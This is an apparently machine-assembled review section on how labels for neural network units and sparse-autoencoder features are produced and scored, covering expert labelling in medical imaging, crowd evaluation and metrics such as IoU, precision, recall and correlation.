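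An expert easily recognised the unit labelled "pectoralis muscle", the chest muscle that often appears at the edge of a mammogram, but the comparison lists no BI-RADS category for it, presumably because it is normal anatomy. If the survey had accepted only BI-RADS terms, the expert would have had to leave the field blank, and the unit would have looked the same as one that nobody could interpret. Whether the unit counts as labelled therefore depends on whether the name has to be in the lexicon.

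The label also does not explain why a cancer classifier has such a unit. The unit may help the network locate a patch within the breast, or it may be a useless by-product of training. An auditor would want to know how much the unit affects predictions. The first study did not measure this, but DeepMiner addresses it directly by selecting units according to their influence.

### Free text or a fixed list

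Free-text labelling allowed the label "pectoralis muscle", but someone then has to decide which labels mean the same thing. One unit in DeepMiner has the label "edge of a mass with circumscribed margins" and another has "masses with smooth edges". These may name the same concept, since circumscribed margins are well-defined, but Wu and colleagues put the first under "mass" and "associated features" and the second under "mass" alone.

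A fixed list of labels avoids this work and makes agreement easy to calculate. For *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), four pathologists looked at real and computer-generated tissue images and assigned each to one class from a list of up to eleven, or marked themselves uncertain. The analysis either leaves out the uncertain answers or treats them as a separate category. Leaving them out tends to raise agreement because it removes the most difficult images, so readers need to know how many answers were uncertain to judge the result.

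It also matters whether experts have to pick a category or only rate a description. Two annotators in *From Input to Output* (2026) did both for 40 SAE features. They rated from 1 to 5 how plausible an explanation was, and chose one of three terms, "Equivalent", "Shift" or "Break". The usual measure of agreement for such tasks is Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

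The κ statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When the ratings were reduced to pass or fail, the annotators agreed on 92.5% of features (κ = 0.826), but they agreed on the choice of term for only 70% (κ = 0.576). The sample was only forty features, but the gap suggests that people can agree that an explanation is plausible and still disagree about how to classify it.

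Experts can also label images and have a program link units to those labels. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, used 1,015 samples of prostate tissue on which panels of three pathologists had outlined nine kinds of structure. Gleason grading rates prostate cancer by structures like these, including sieve-like cribriform glands. They then continued training an SAE so that a small number of its features would predict, at each point of the tissue, what fraction of the three pathologists had marked each structure. This gave names to 69 of the 2,048 features without any pathologist having to look at a feature. But the training partly shaped the features to fit the names, so the result does not show what the SAE would have represented without them.

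Three of the nine structures had too few places marked by two or more pathologists for reliable use, which left six. The names fit sets of features better than they fit single features. Zafeiriou and colleagues used held-out samples to check whether each feature was more strongly associated with its own structure than with any other.

| Structure | Features with this name | Most strongly associated with it |
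|---|---|---|
| Well-formed glands | 16 | 16 |
| Cribriform glands | 24 | 20 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 17 | 10 |
| Cords | 15 | 14 |
| Solid groups | 12 | 3 |
| Comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside glands) | 5 | 1 |

Solid groups and comedonecrosis share most of their features with cords, because the pathologists often drew these structures in the same places. The name of a single feature labelled as solid groups or comedonecrosis therefore doesn't reliably indicate what the feature responds to.

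Zafeiriou and colleagues also measured how much the named features matter by switching them off, which is more direct than DeepMiner's multiplication. Switching off the named features for Gleason pattern 3 reduced the grading network's pattern 3 predictions by 97.6%. The reduction was 89.9% for pattern 5 but only 48.7% for pattern 4, so the network relies heavily on unnamed features to recognise pattern 4.

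### What the experts get to see

In both mammogram surveys, experts could look at the whole mammogram around a patch. This helps them recognise a finding, because radiologists are used to reading complete images. But the networks processed one patch at a time while the units' activations were recorded, so nothing outside the patch can have activated the unit. If an expert recognises a cancer from its surroundings and writes "advanced cancers", the label may include information that was not in the unit's input. One remedy is to ask for a label from the patches alone, then show the mammogram and record whether the expert changes the label.

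Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues say in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* that top examples are often not enough for tissue images, because the images are complex, the relevant differences are subtle, and pathologists often understand a feature better by comparison. They therefore trained an image generator to turn a model's activations back into pictures. They raised one SAE feature step by step, kept the others fixed, and showed pathologists the series. As a feature labelled "lymphocyte" rose, more of these immune cells appeared in the pictures. A series like this separates the feature from whatever else appears in its top images. But the pictures also depend on the generator, so if lymphocytes and some other structure usually occurred together in its training images, it might draw both even if the feature represented only lymphocytes.

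The mammogram surveys showed experts only the patches that activated a unit most. Adding patches that look similar but leave the unit inactive would help experts see where the label stops applying. This comparison is easier to set up because it needs no generator.

### Recording disagreement

Researchers who have several experts can accept a label from any one of them, require a majority, average their answers or have them discuss the unit until they agree. Each rule gives a different share of units labelled. Researchers can leave the choice of rule until the analysis if the experts work independently and every answer is kept. They also need these separate answers to use statistical methods for combining raters.

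Disagreement between experts can be informative. Pathologists often disagree about the boundaries between neighbouring Gleason patterns, so Zafeiriou and colleagues kept the votes as fractions. A place that one of three pathologists marked counted as one third. A majority vote would have turned it into a "no" and made the category look more clearly defined than it is in practice. How much experts agree may also depend on the kind of category, but two mammogram readers and 60 units are too few to settle this.

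### When labelling takes an expert

Crowd workers can label far more units than experts can. They labelled about 20,000 for MILAN, while DeepMiner's two experts saw 60. Training seems to matter little for everyday language. For *C²R* (2026), three people with high-school-level English explained 30 SAE features of a small language model and predicted when the features would be active, which required no expertise in linguistics. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's in 97.3% of cases, though a high match rate is easy to reach if most of the correct answers are "inactive". Their scores correlated less closely with the model's, at 0.74.

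Labelling units that respond to features of mammograms takes medical knowledge. One of DeepMiner's labels is "malignant pleomorphic calcifications", meaning calcium deposits of varying shape that indicate cancer. A crowd worker would probably have written "white dots", which is true but would not separate this unit from the one labelled "benign vascular calcifications".

Expertise also creates a problem, because specialists are trained to infer a diagnosis from an appearance. The survey encouraged this by asking how each phenomenon related to cancer. The label "pleomorphic calcifications" describes the patches, but adding "malignant" predicts that the unit will respond less to similar deposits that are harmless. Ten or twenty top patches, all from cancers, cannot confirm that prediction. It would be safer to record and test the appearance and the diagnosis separately.

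Many recent medical studies do not use expert labellers. Nakka (2025), in *Mammo-SAE*, checked SAE features of a mammogram model against regions already marked as masses or suspicious calcifications. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) used a language model to judge whether features corresponded to single concepts. Checking against marked regions works well for findings that someone has marked, but it would not have revealed the pectoralis muscle. A language model might have, if it reads mammograms well enough.

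### Experts as judges of ready-made labels

Experts can also test labels that a language model has written, which takes less of their time. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, studied a system that searches medical texts. They trained an SAE on the system's embeddings of questions and passages. They then had MedGemma, a small medical language model, describe each feature after reading the five passages and five questions that activated it most, and two passages that did not activate it.

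Five medical experts then read 30 feature descriptions, each paired with a passage, and rated whether the feature would be active on a four-point scale from "Definitely not" to "Definitely yes". The feature was active in 15 passages. The experts' average rating correlated with whether the feature was active at r = 0.81, where 1 is perfect, and had an AUROC of 0.92. The average rating was right for 27 passages. In the other three, the feature was active when the experts expected it not to be, so those descriptions may have been too narrow.

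This is good evidence that some of the descriptions are accurate, but several choices made success more likely. The 30 features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores. Those scores measure how well a language model predicts activation from the description, so Bouchacourt and Brison selected features for doing well on almost the same test that the experts then took. They scored 2,379 features in their main SAE, of which 60 would be the top 2.5%. Averaging five people also cancels out individual mistakes, and they report no results for single experts. A feature counted as active only if it was among the 20 strongest for the passage, and as inactive only if it was completely off, so the test excluded the weak activations in between, where a description is most likely to fail.

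The word "transfer" in the title refers to a different experiment, which involved no experts. Bouchacourt and Brison wrote the descriptions from one collection of medical texts, CURE, and reused them unchanged on five others. MedGemma used the descriptions to predict the activations. Averaged over all scored features, its predictions correlated with the actual activations at 0.44 on CURE and at 0.23 to 0.33 on the other collections, so the descriptions still predict something on new medical texts, though clearly less. Descriptions of the original embedding dimensions reached only 0.21 on CURE itself. Bouchacourt and Brison do not state which collection the experts' passages came from, so the 0.81 is not evidence of transfer.

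### One label, many units

A label can be accurate and still fail to pick out a unit. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 SAE features from two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Marks, Rager and colleagues had labelled them by hand for earlier work on how such models process sentences. The 722 features have only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them share their label with at least one other feature. The commonest label, "plural nouns", belongs to 101 features. (McCann's counts for the two models add up to 747, and the single duplicate mentioned does not explain the difference.)

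McCann expresses the loss in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Picking one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits. If n features share a label, a reader who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to find the right one. This averages 2.85 bits across all features, so a label supplies 6.65 of the 9.50 bits, or 70%. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features. The label "plural nouns" alone accounts for roughly a third of the remaining uncertainty.

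The rate of overlap would probably be lower in a random sample of features, because this collection focuses on a narrow part of grammar. Thirteen of the fifteen most common labels contain the word "singular" or "plural". On the other hand, McCann counts only identical wording, so "plural NPs" (noun phrases) and "plural nouns" count as different labels. McCann expects labels written by language models to overlap even more, but has not measured this. They could overlap less, since language models sometimes write very specific labels, such as the one for a "gas-station fuel nozzle".

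Some features share a label because of how the model represents a concept, not because of careless labelling. The 101 features are spread over 18 places in the two models, and a model may well represent plural nouns at several stages of processing, but that still leaves between five and six features per place on average. Features with the same label can also differ in ways that the label omits. *Med-SegLens* (2026) describes models that outline brain tumours, in which each category of tumour or tissue has several SAE features that differ in location, shape or scale. The annotators of the language features also recorded such differences. Their notes on "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific texts and several languages, details that are lost if a researcher keeps only the label.

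A shared label is a problem when it serves as a name, though it does no harm to a reader who only wants to know roughly what a unit responds to. If an engineer reports that switching off "the plural nouns feature" changed a model's output, nobody can repeat the experiment without knowing which of the 101 features with that label was switched off. DeepMiner avoids this by printing each unit's number next to its label. Similarly, an auditor who monitors one unit labelled "deception" may overlook others with the same label. Attaching the label to a group of units can be better. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared features of image models with concepts that people had annotated, and consistently found better matches when several features could represent one concept together.

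McCann proposes a test of whether a label distinguishes a unit from similar ones. A judge sees two texts, one that activates the unit but not a similar unit, and one that does the reverse. Knowing only the first unit's label, the judge has to pick the text that activates it. If both units respond to plural nouns, a judge given the label "plural nouns" would be right about half the time, but one given "plural nouns in algebra" might do much better. McCann has not yet run the test, which would take about 32 times as many judgements per unit as an ordinary check of whether a label predicts activation.

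## Scoring how well a label fits a unit

Some scores count both a unit's misses and its responses to things outside the label, while others count only one of these errors. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which errors lower it.

### Overlap between a channel and a concept

Network Dissection scores a channel by its IoU with each concept in Broden. IoU needs a yes or no at every pixel, while a channel's map holds graded activations, so Zhou and colleagues first set a threshold for each channel. They run all of Broden through the network and choose the threshold T that only 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed, counting every location in every image. The maps are coarser than the annotations, so they enlarge each map by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours. The pixels that reach T form the channel's mask M. If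 L is the region that people outlined for a concept, the score is

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

where |·| counts pixels and each sum runs over many images. The channel gets the concept with the highest IoU as its label, provided that this IoU is above 0.04.

This cut-off is low. Suppose the channel's mask covers 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 3,000, and 200 pixels lie in both. Together they cover 3,800 pixels, so the IoU is 200/3,800, or 0.053, and the channel passes, even though 80% of its mask lies outside the concept and it misses 93% of the concept's area.

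A higher IoU cut-off is not always better, because the activation threshold limits the IoU that a channel can reach. If the mask covers 0.5% of all pixels and a concept covers 5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.005/0.05 = 0.1, even if the whole mask lies on the concept. With a mask of this size, a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can never reach the 0.04 cut-off. Zhou and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes how many channels get labels but leaves the ranking of networks stable. This supports comparisons between networks, but it is not evidence that a label with an IoU of 0.053 is accurate.

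The sums also leave out many images, because for each concept Zhou and colleagues count only images that have at least one annotation of the same kind. The IoU for "striped", for example, depends only on images with texture annotations. This is reasonable, because nobody annotated textures in the street photographs, and counting those as "not striped" would penalise a channel for responding to real stripes. But the rule also hides real errors. Suppose that, in the texture images, a channel's mask covers 2,000 pixels, the striped areas cover 4,000, and 1,000 pixels lie in both. The IoU is 1,000/5,000 = 0.2. If the channel also covers 20,000 pixels of plain walls in street photographs, the score stays at 0.2. Including those pixels would lower it to 1,000/25,000 = 0.04, and the channel would fail.

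An IoU of 0.2 for a texture and an IoU of 0.2 for an object are hard to compare, because they come from different images with different opportunities for error. Texture and scene annotations cover the whole image, so a channel that responds only to beds will overlap with a small part of each "bedroom" image, however reliably it responds to bedrooms. The program still compares IoUs across kinds of label when it picks the best one. In one case, people labelled a channel "windows" and the program labelled it "chequered". Both labels are plausible, and the difference in IoU is weak evidence for choosing between them.

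### Distance and rank for word categories

Embedding dimensions have no regions to overlap, so Şenel and colleagues compare the values of a category's words with those of the rest of the vocabulary. The category's average is not enough on its own. Words for jobs have similar averages in two dimensions of their embedding, 0.38 and 0.44, but the whole vocabulary averages 0.37 in the first and −0.05 in the second, so only the second separates jobs from other words.

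They therefore use the Bhattacharyya distance, which compares both the averages and the spread:

D = ¼ · ln[¼ · (σₚ²/σ_q² + σ_q²/σₚ² + 2)] + ¼ · (μₚ − μ_q)² / (σₚ² + σ_q²)

Here p stands for the category's words, q for all other words, μ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation. The distance is 0 if both groups have the same mean and spread, and it has no upper limit. The formula assumes the values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). This is reasonable because 255 of the 300 dimensions passed a test for normality and the others came close.

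A large distance does not always justify a label. On one dimension, car words and the vocabulary have similar means, −0.08 and −0.04, but their standard deviations are 0.15 and 0.35. Using the vocabulary's figures for q, the first term of the formula is about 0.161 and the second about 0.003, so the total of 0.164 comes almost entirely from the car words being bunched together. Because they are bunched near the middle, someone who sorted the vocabulary by this dimension and read both ends of the list would be unlikely to think of cars.

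The interpretability score of Şenel and colleagues is closer to what such a reader does. For a category of n words, they take the λ·n words at one end of the sorted list and calculate

score = 100 × (category words among those λ·n words) / n

With 20 category words and λ = 5, the score is the percentage of those words that appear in the top 100 words of a dimension's ranked list. If 6 of the 20 appear, the score is 30. The bottom 100 words are scored the same way, and the higher score counts. A dimension's score is that of its best category, and the embedding's score is the average over all dimensions. A λ of 1 is the strictest setting. The paper recommends 5, by analogy with tests that accept a correct answer anywhere in the top five guesses.

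A score of 30 is far above chance for a category chosen in advance. A hundred words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would include 0.04 of the 20 category words on average, for a score of 0.2. Chance scores are higher when the program picks the best of 110 categories at either end, and they rise further with more categories. Şenel and colleagues therefore also scored an embedding made of random numbers, and the real embedding's average score was close to that baseline. A label may still fit a particular dimension, but the average gives little reason to expect it.

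A score of 30 here means that 30% of the category's words are in the top 100, but only 6% of the top 100 words belong to the category. The other 94 words do not affect the score. Even a perfect score of 100 would leave 80 words in the top 100 that are outside the category.

### Precision and recall

Those two percentages are the unit's recall and precision as a detector for the concept in its label. Recall is the fraction of inputs with the concept that activate the unit, or 1 minus the miss rate. Precision is the fraction of activating inputs that contain the concept. The channel with an IoU of 0.053 has a precision of 20% and a recall of 6.7%, counted in pixels. The F1 score, another common measure, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order.

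Work on concept induction shows how far precision and recall can differ. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) labels the 64 units in the last hidden layer of a network that recognises ten types of scene. For each unit, a reasoning program takes images that activate the unit and images that do not, then searches a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories for a description that fits the first group and excludes the second. The program ranks descriptions by coverage, the fraction of images they place in the correct group. If 40 images activate a unit and 60 do not, a label that fits 30 of the 40 and 15 of the 60 correctly includes 30 images and correctly excludes 45, so its coverage is 75%.

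A follow-up, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), searched Google Images for the labels and measured how often each unit responded to images with and without the concept in its label. The last two columns count only activations above 20% or 60% of the unit's maximum.

| Label | Unit | Active with the concept | Active without it | Without it, above 20% | Without it, above 60% |
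|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffet | 62 | 83.6% | 32.7% | 12.4% | 0.8% |
| Central reservation | 43 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 2.9% |
| Skyscraper | 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% | 1.0% |
| Skyscraper | 22, 54 and 63 together | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

Unit 43 responds to nearly every image of a central reservation, the strip that divides a road, but also to 85% of images without one. A researcher who checked only recall would call the label excellent. Raising the threshold removes most of the false alarms but usually loses some true cases. Requiring several units to be active at once also helps. With three skyscraper units, false alarms fall from 54.9% to 29.1%, and recall drops by only four percentage points.

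Dalal and colleagues define a label's "error margin" as the percentage of images without the concept that activate the unit. They interpret the 12.4% for "buffet" to mean that, when the unit is active above that threshold, the detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. This does not follow, because the error rate among detections also depends on how common buffets are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a buffet. If the unit exceeds the 20% threshold on 84 of those and on about 1,225 of the other 9,900, then 94% of the detections are wrong. The error would be near 12.4% only if about half the images showed buffets. Similarly, when an auditor uses a unit to detect something rare, such as deception, most detections can be wrong even if the unit has a low false-alarm rate.

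The choice of examples also affects which label the program finds. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) counts an image as positive if its activation is at least 80% of the unit's maximum, and as negative if it is above zero but at most 20%. The search excludes images in between and those with no activation. This gives the program two clearly different groups, but a label could fit many of the excluded images without losing any coverage. The study keeps 30% of its images for validation, which could catch such a label.

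### Which scores notice a bad label

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) brings 19 evaluation methods into one framework, in which each method compares a list of how active the unit is on each input with a list of how well the label fits each input. The methods differ in the formula for comparing the lists, who or what judges the fit, whether they score whole inputs or parts such as pixels or words, and the probe dataset.

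The paper's opening example has six photographs of animals (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that responds only to the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" is too broad a label but has the same precision as "pet", while "dog" and "cat" are too narrow but have the same recall as "pet". IoU is highest for "pet", the right label. The table uses the definitions of precision and recall given earlier. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.

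The most common human evaluation shows people a unit's top inputs and asks whether the label fits them. This measures only precision, so "animal" would pass as a label for a unit that responds only to dogs. Zhou and colleagues checked Network Dissection's labels this way, with fifteen images per channel.

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for any score of how well a label fits a unit. Both begin with the concept that fits a unit best and a list of the inputs that contain it. The Missing Labels Test removes a random half of the list, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds random other inputs until the list is twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests. To pass, it must fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in each test. They ran the tests on vision and language models,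 and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

These are the results on real units for some of the 18 scores:

| Score | Units whose score fell, Missing Labels | Units whose score fell, Extra Labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| AUROC, unit as detector | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
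| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |

AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Correlation is the Pearson correlation between activation and the presence of the concept. Only the five passing scores in the table clearly passed.

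Most failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images show stripes and a unit responds to exactly those 10. If a label covers only 5 of them, it still agrees with the unit on 9,995 images, so accuracy falls by 0.0005. AUROC falls by even less, because the 5 missed images are a tiny part of the 9,995 that now count as negatives. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. Most scores work well for concepts present in at least a tenth of the inputs. SAE features, however, are trained to activate rarely, and accuracy and AUROC are weakest when activations are rare.

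The last row of the table matters for language models, where researchers often take half of their sample from the strongest activations and half at random because running a judge on every input takes too much compute. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this kind of sampling with 25 inputs of each sort. The inputs that an overly broad label wrongly covers are rare, so 25 random inputs will probably include none of them. Correlation then fails a test that it passes on a uniform sample. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues used a rank correlation with the same kind of sampling for SAE features. That version also fails, so their scores could have missed labels that were too broad.

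The SEMCAT score was not one of the 18, but the same reasoning applies to it. If all 20 words of a category fill the top 20 places in a dimension, the score is 100. If ten of those words are then removed from the category at random, the score with the more lenient setting, λ = 5, is based on the top 50 words. These include all ten remaining category words, so the score stays at 100 and does not show that the category has become too narrow. With λ = 1, the score would be based on only the top ten words, which would include about five of the remaining ten, so it would fall to about 50.

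Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. IoU passes because it falls when a label gets worse, but this does not show that 0.04 is a sensible cut-off. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also tested how well each score separates right from wrong labels on units whose concept they knew, such as those that output a class. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and IoU and F1 (both 0.81). Scores that use graded activations may have an advantage because no single threshold suits every unit. The researchers recommend correlation over cosine similarity because adding 1 to every activation, which does not change what a unit responds to, reduced cosine similarity's result on one model from 0.90 to 0.04. The ranking is less certain than the test failures because units in hidden layers may behave differently from output units.

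### Generated images and human judges

Open labels such as "splashes of water" have no ready-made annotations. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives the label to an image generator and compares the unit's activations on the generated images with those on a control set of photographs. Its two scores are AUROC and the difference between the two average activations divided by the standard deviation on the control set. For output units of one image classifier, correct labels had an average AUROC of 0.98 and random labels 0.47.

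This shows that the method can tell a correct label from an unrelated one, which is much easier than telling it from one that is slightly too narrow. AUROC used in this way and the plain difference in averages both fail the Missing Labels Test. If a unit responds to all dogs but is labelled "poodle", the generated poodles will activate it strongly. Other dogs in the control set will also activate it, which is evidence that the label is too narrow, but there are too few of them to change the score much. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining generated images, which can measure recall, with human ratings of top inputs, which can measure precision.

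Human judges can also score a label over the full range of activations, if researchers choose the images carefully. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having three crowd workers check one label against every image in a large dataset would cost about $600. Random samples are cheaper but often contain no example of the concept. The study therefore samples more heavily from images that activate the unit or that a model predicts contain the concept, and corrects for the uneven sampling when calculating the score. This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 30.

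The workers also misjudged about 13% of images. If 50 of 50,000 images contain a concept, that error rate produces about 6,500 false positives and only 44 true positives. The study combines the workers' answers with the model's estimate of how likely the concept was in the first place. Each label then needed only two workers and 90 images, and cost $0.72.

The study scored 1,000 unit-label pairs from five labelling methods and two image classifiers. The methods' average correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.19. The workers' remaining errors probably lower these numbers, and a short label cannot predict how strongly a unit responds, but the correlations are still low for labels that mostly looked relevant to the top images. The best method was the only one designed to explain the whole range of activations. It beat two newer methods based on language models, which tended to produce labels too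 specific for the weaker activations.

The study suggests using expert raters for specialised fields. With 90 images and two raters per label, scoring the 45 units that DeepMiner's experts named would take 8,100 judgements.

### Contrastive examples

It takes less work to find the limits of a label by using inputs that resemble the top examples but leave the unit inactive. The mammogram surveys lacked such inputs. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) selects these contrastive examples automatically. For each top image, it searches the probe dataset for the most similar image among those that activate the unit less than the unit's average. An embedding model such as CLIP measures the similarity.

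They first used the pairs to get better candidate labels. A vision-language model was shown a grid of nine top images and a grid of nine contrastive ones, and was prompted to describe what appeared only in the first. For 200 SAE features with three labels each, this gave an average of 529 different labels out of 600, compared with 390 from top images alone. When one feature's top images showed women in various settings and the contrastive images mostly showed men, the new labels mentioned women instead of the activity.

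The second use is in choosing among candidates. CLIP represents images and texts as vectors in the same space, so a program can pick the label whose vector lies closest to those of the top images. Bouanani and colleagues first subtract what each top image x⁺ shares with its contrastive partner x⁻:

v = φ(x⁺) − γ · ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ · φ(x⁻)

Here φ gives an image's vector, scaled to length 1, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product, which measures how similar two vectors are. The constant γ sets how much of the shared direction to remove, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. Nearly all the top images of one SAE feature contained spiders, and other methods labelled the feature "spider" or "garden spider". The contrastive images contained spiders and insects but no webs. After the subtraction, the label became "spider web", and generated images of webs activated the feature strongly.

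Subtracting too much can spoil a good label. The contrastive images for an elephant feature showed other animals in similar landscapes, so subtracting them removed most of the animal content, and the program chose "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5 it chose "African elephant". The problem was worse for skin lesions, where top and contrastive images had an average similarity of 0.96 and full subtraction removed much of the useful information. With γ = 0.5 and candidates written from contrastive pairs, the method had the highest correlation with activation in that experiment, 0.25. On one feature, full subtraction replaced "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the picture was taken, with "longitudinal nail streaks".

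How much contrastive examples help depends on the score. Images generated from full-subtraction labels activated the units 14% more strongly on average than images generated from labels made by the same method without contrastive examples. But this score uses only images made to fit the label, so a label that is too narrow can score very well. Correlation on real photographs, which is sensitive to labels being either too narrow or too broad, rose only from 0.233 to 0.242 with the standard list of candidates, while a method that fits the whole range of activations reached 0.276. Contrastive examples clearly help separate a concept from things that often accompany it, but the evidence that they improve labels over the full range of inputs is much weaker.

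## Comparing the reliability of labels between kinds of category

Researchers often summarise label quality in one number. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that four clinicians rated the plausibility of SAE features from hospital prediction models at 4.07 to 4.40 on average, presumably out of 5. These averages don't show whether features about the heart were rated as highly as features about the kidneys.

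Suppose nₖ units belong to kind k, and people accept a fraction pₖ of their labels. Then

overall acceptance = Σ nₖ·pₖ / Σ nₖ

Kinds with many units dominate the overall figure. That figure can change because the labels of some kind get better or worse, or because the mix of kinds changes. Readers need nₖ and pₖ for every kind to tell these causes apart.

### The human evaluation of AlexNet's labels

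Zhou and colleagues reported both numbers when they tested whether people accept Network Dissection's labels for AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers. To produce human labels for comparison, three crowd workers looked at each unit's top image patches, wrote a short phrase and stated how confident they were. The unit's human label was the most common phrase, or the one given with the most confidence if all three differed. Raters then judged whether each human label was valid, and Zhou and colleagues kept only the units whose labels passed, 194 of 256 in the last layer.

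In the main test, raters saw one label and fifteen images with highlighted patches, and voted on whether the label described most of the patches. Human and automatic labels came in random order, and the raters did not know which was which. None of these people were experts. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, the source of the human labels, describes its workers as "naive annotators" who were expected to be less biased. The results therefore describe how laypeople judge everyday photographs, and radiologists judging mammograms might show a different pattern.

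These are the results for the last convolutional layer:

| Kind | Units | Human label accepted | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |
| Part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |
| All | 194 | 91% | 71% |

The overall 71% for automatic labels is close to the 75% for objects because objects make up 59% of the units. The overall figure does not show that raters rejected most of the texture labels.

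Averages can also mislead in comparisons between layers. Raters accepted a much smaller share of Network Dissection's automatic labels in the second layer (56%) than in the last layer, but the mix of kinds alone could explain the gap. Textures and colours make up 98 of the second layer's 126 units, and with that mix, the last layer's acceptance rates would give an average of 57%. The average also hides two differences between the layers. Raters accepted texture labels more often in the second layer than in the last (58% against 39%) and object labels less often (59% against 75%).

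### Which differences the unit counts can support

For textures, the percentages mean that raters accepted 22 of the 23 human labels and 9 of the 23 automatic ones. If the two kinds of label were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The gap also appears in earlier layers. For the 231 texture units across all five layers, raters accepted about 82% of the human labels and 48% of the automatic ones. For the 114 object units, they accepted 103 human labels and 85 automatic ones, a gap that is also hard to attribute to chance.

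For scenes, the automatic labels did better than the human labels by one unit, 18 of 21 against 17 of 21. In the fourth layer, which has 14 scene units, the human labels did better, by 71% to 29%. These results are not good evidence that Network Dissection labels scenes better than people do. For materials, the gap is two units out of eight. The automatic labels were accepted 75% of the time for both materials and objects, but the 95% confidence interval is about 41% to 93% for materials and 66% to 82% for objects.

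The automatic labels were clearly worse for textures than for objects. The human labels ranged from 81% to 100% across kinds of category, but most kinds had so few units that none of the differences between them is clear.

The test also favoured the human labels, because it included a unit only if raters had already accepted its human label. The 91% is therefore close to the result of a repeat vote, in which raters rejected 18 of 194 labels that had passed before, and it gives a rough idea of how inconsistent the raters were. In the first layer, they rejected 6 of 19 human labels for textures. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people find textures difficult to label, but raters accepted 22 of 23 texture labels in the last layer, which suggests that the difficulty has more to do with early layers than with textures in general.

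The table probably sorts units by their automatic labels, because its six kinds are those of Broden, whereas the crowd workers had used groups that put materials and textures together. If so, the unit that people called "windows" and the program called "chequered" counts as a texture unit with a bad label, although it may respond to an object. The low acceptance rate would then mean that Network Dissection's texture labels are often wrong, but not necessarily that it does badly at labelling units that respond to textures. Testing how well it labels those units would require sorting the units by kind without using the labels under test.

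### Kappa for each type of feature

*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) examines which SAE features from a language model help predict brain activity in people listening to stories. GPT-4 sorted the features into five types after reading the 20 words or word fragments that activated each one most. Semantic features respond to meaning, syntactic features to grammatical role, and lexical features to surface form, such as a suffix. Prediction features track how uncertain the language model is about the next word, and "other" features have no consistent pattern. Two graduate students in computational linguistics, neither of them an author, then sorted 500 of the features themselves, 100 from each of GPT-4's types.

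Guo and colleagues report κ = 0.81 overall. By type, κ is 0.83 for syntactic features, 0.80 for lexical, 0.78 for semantic, 0.74 for prediction and 0.58 for "other".

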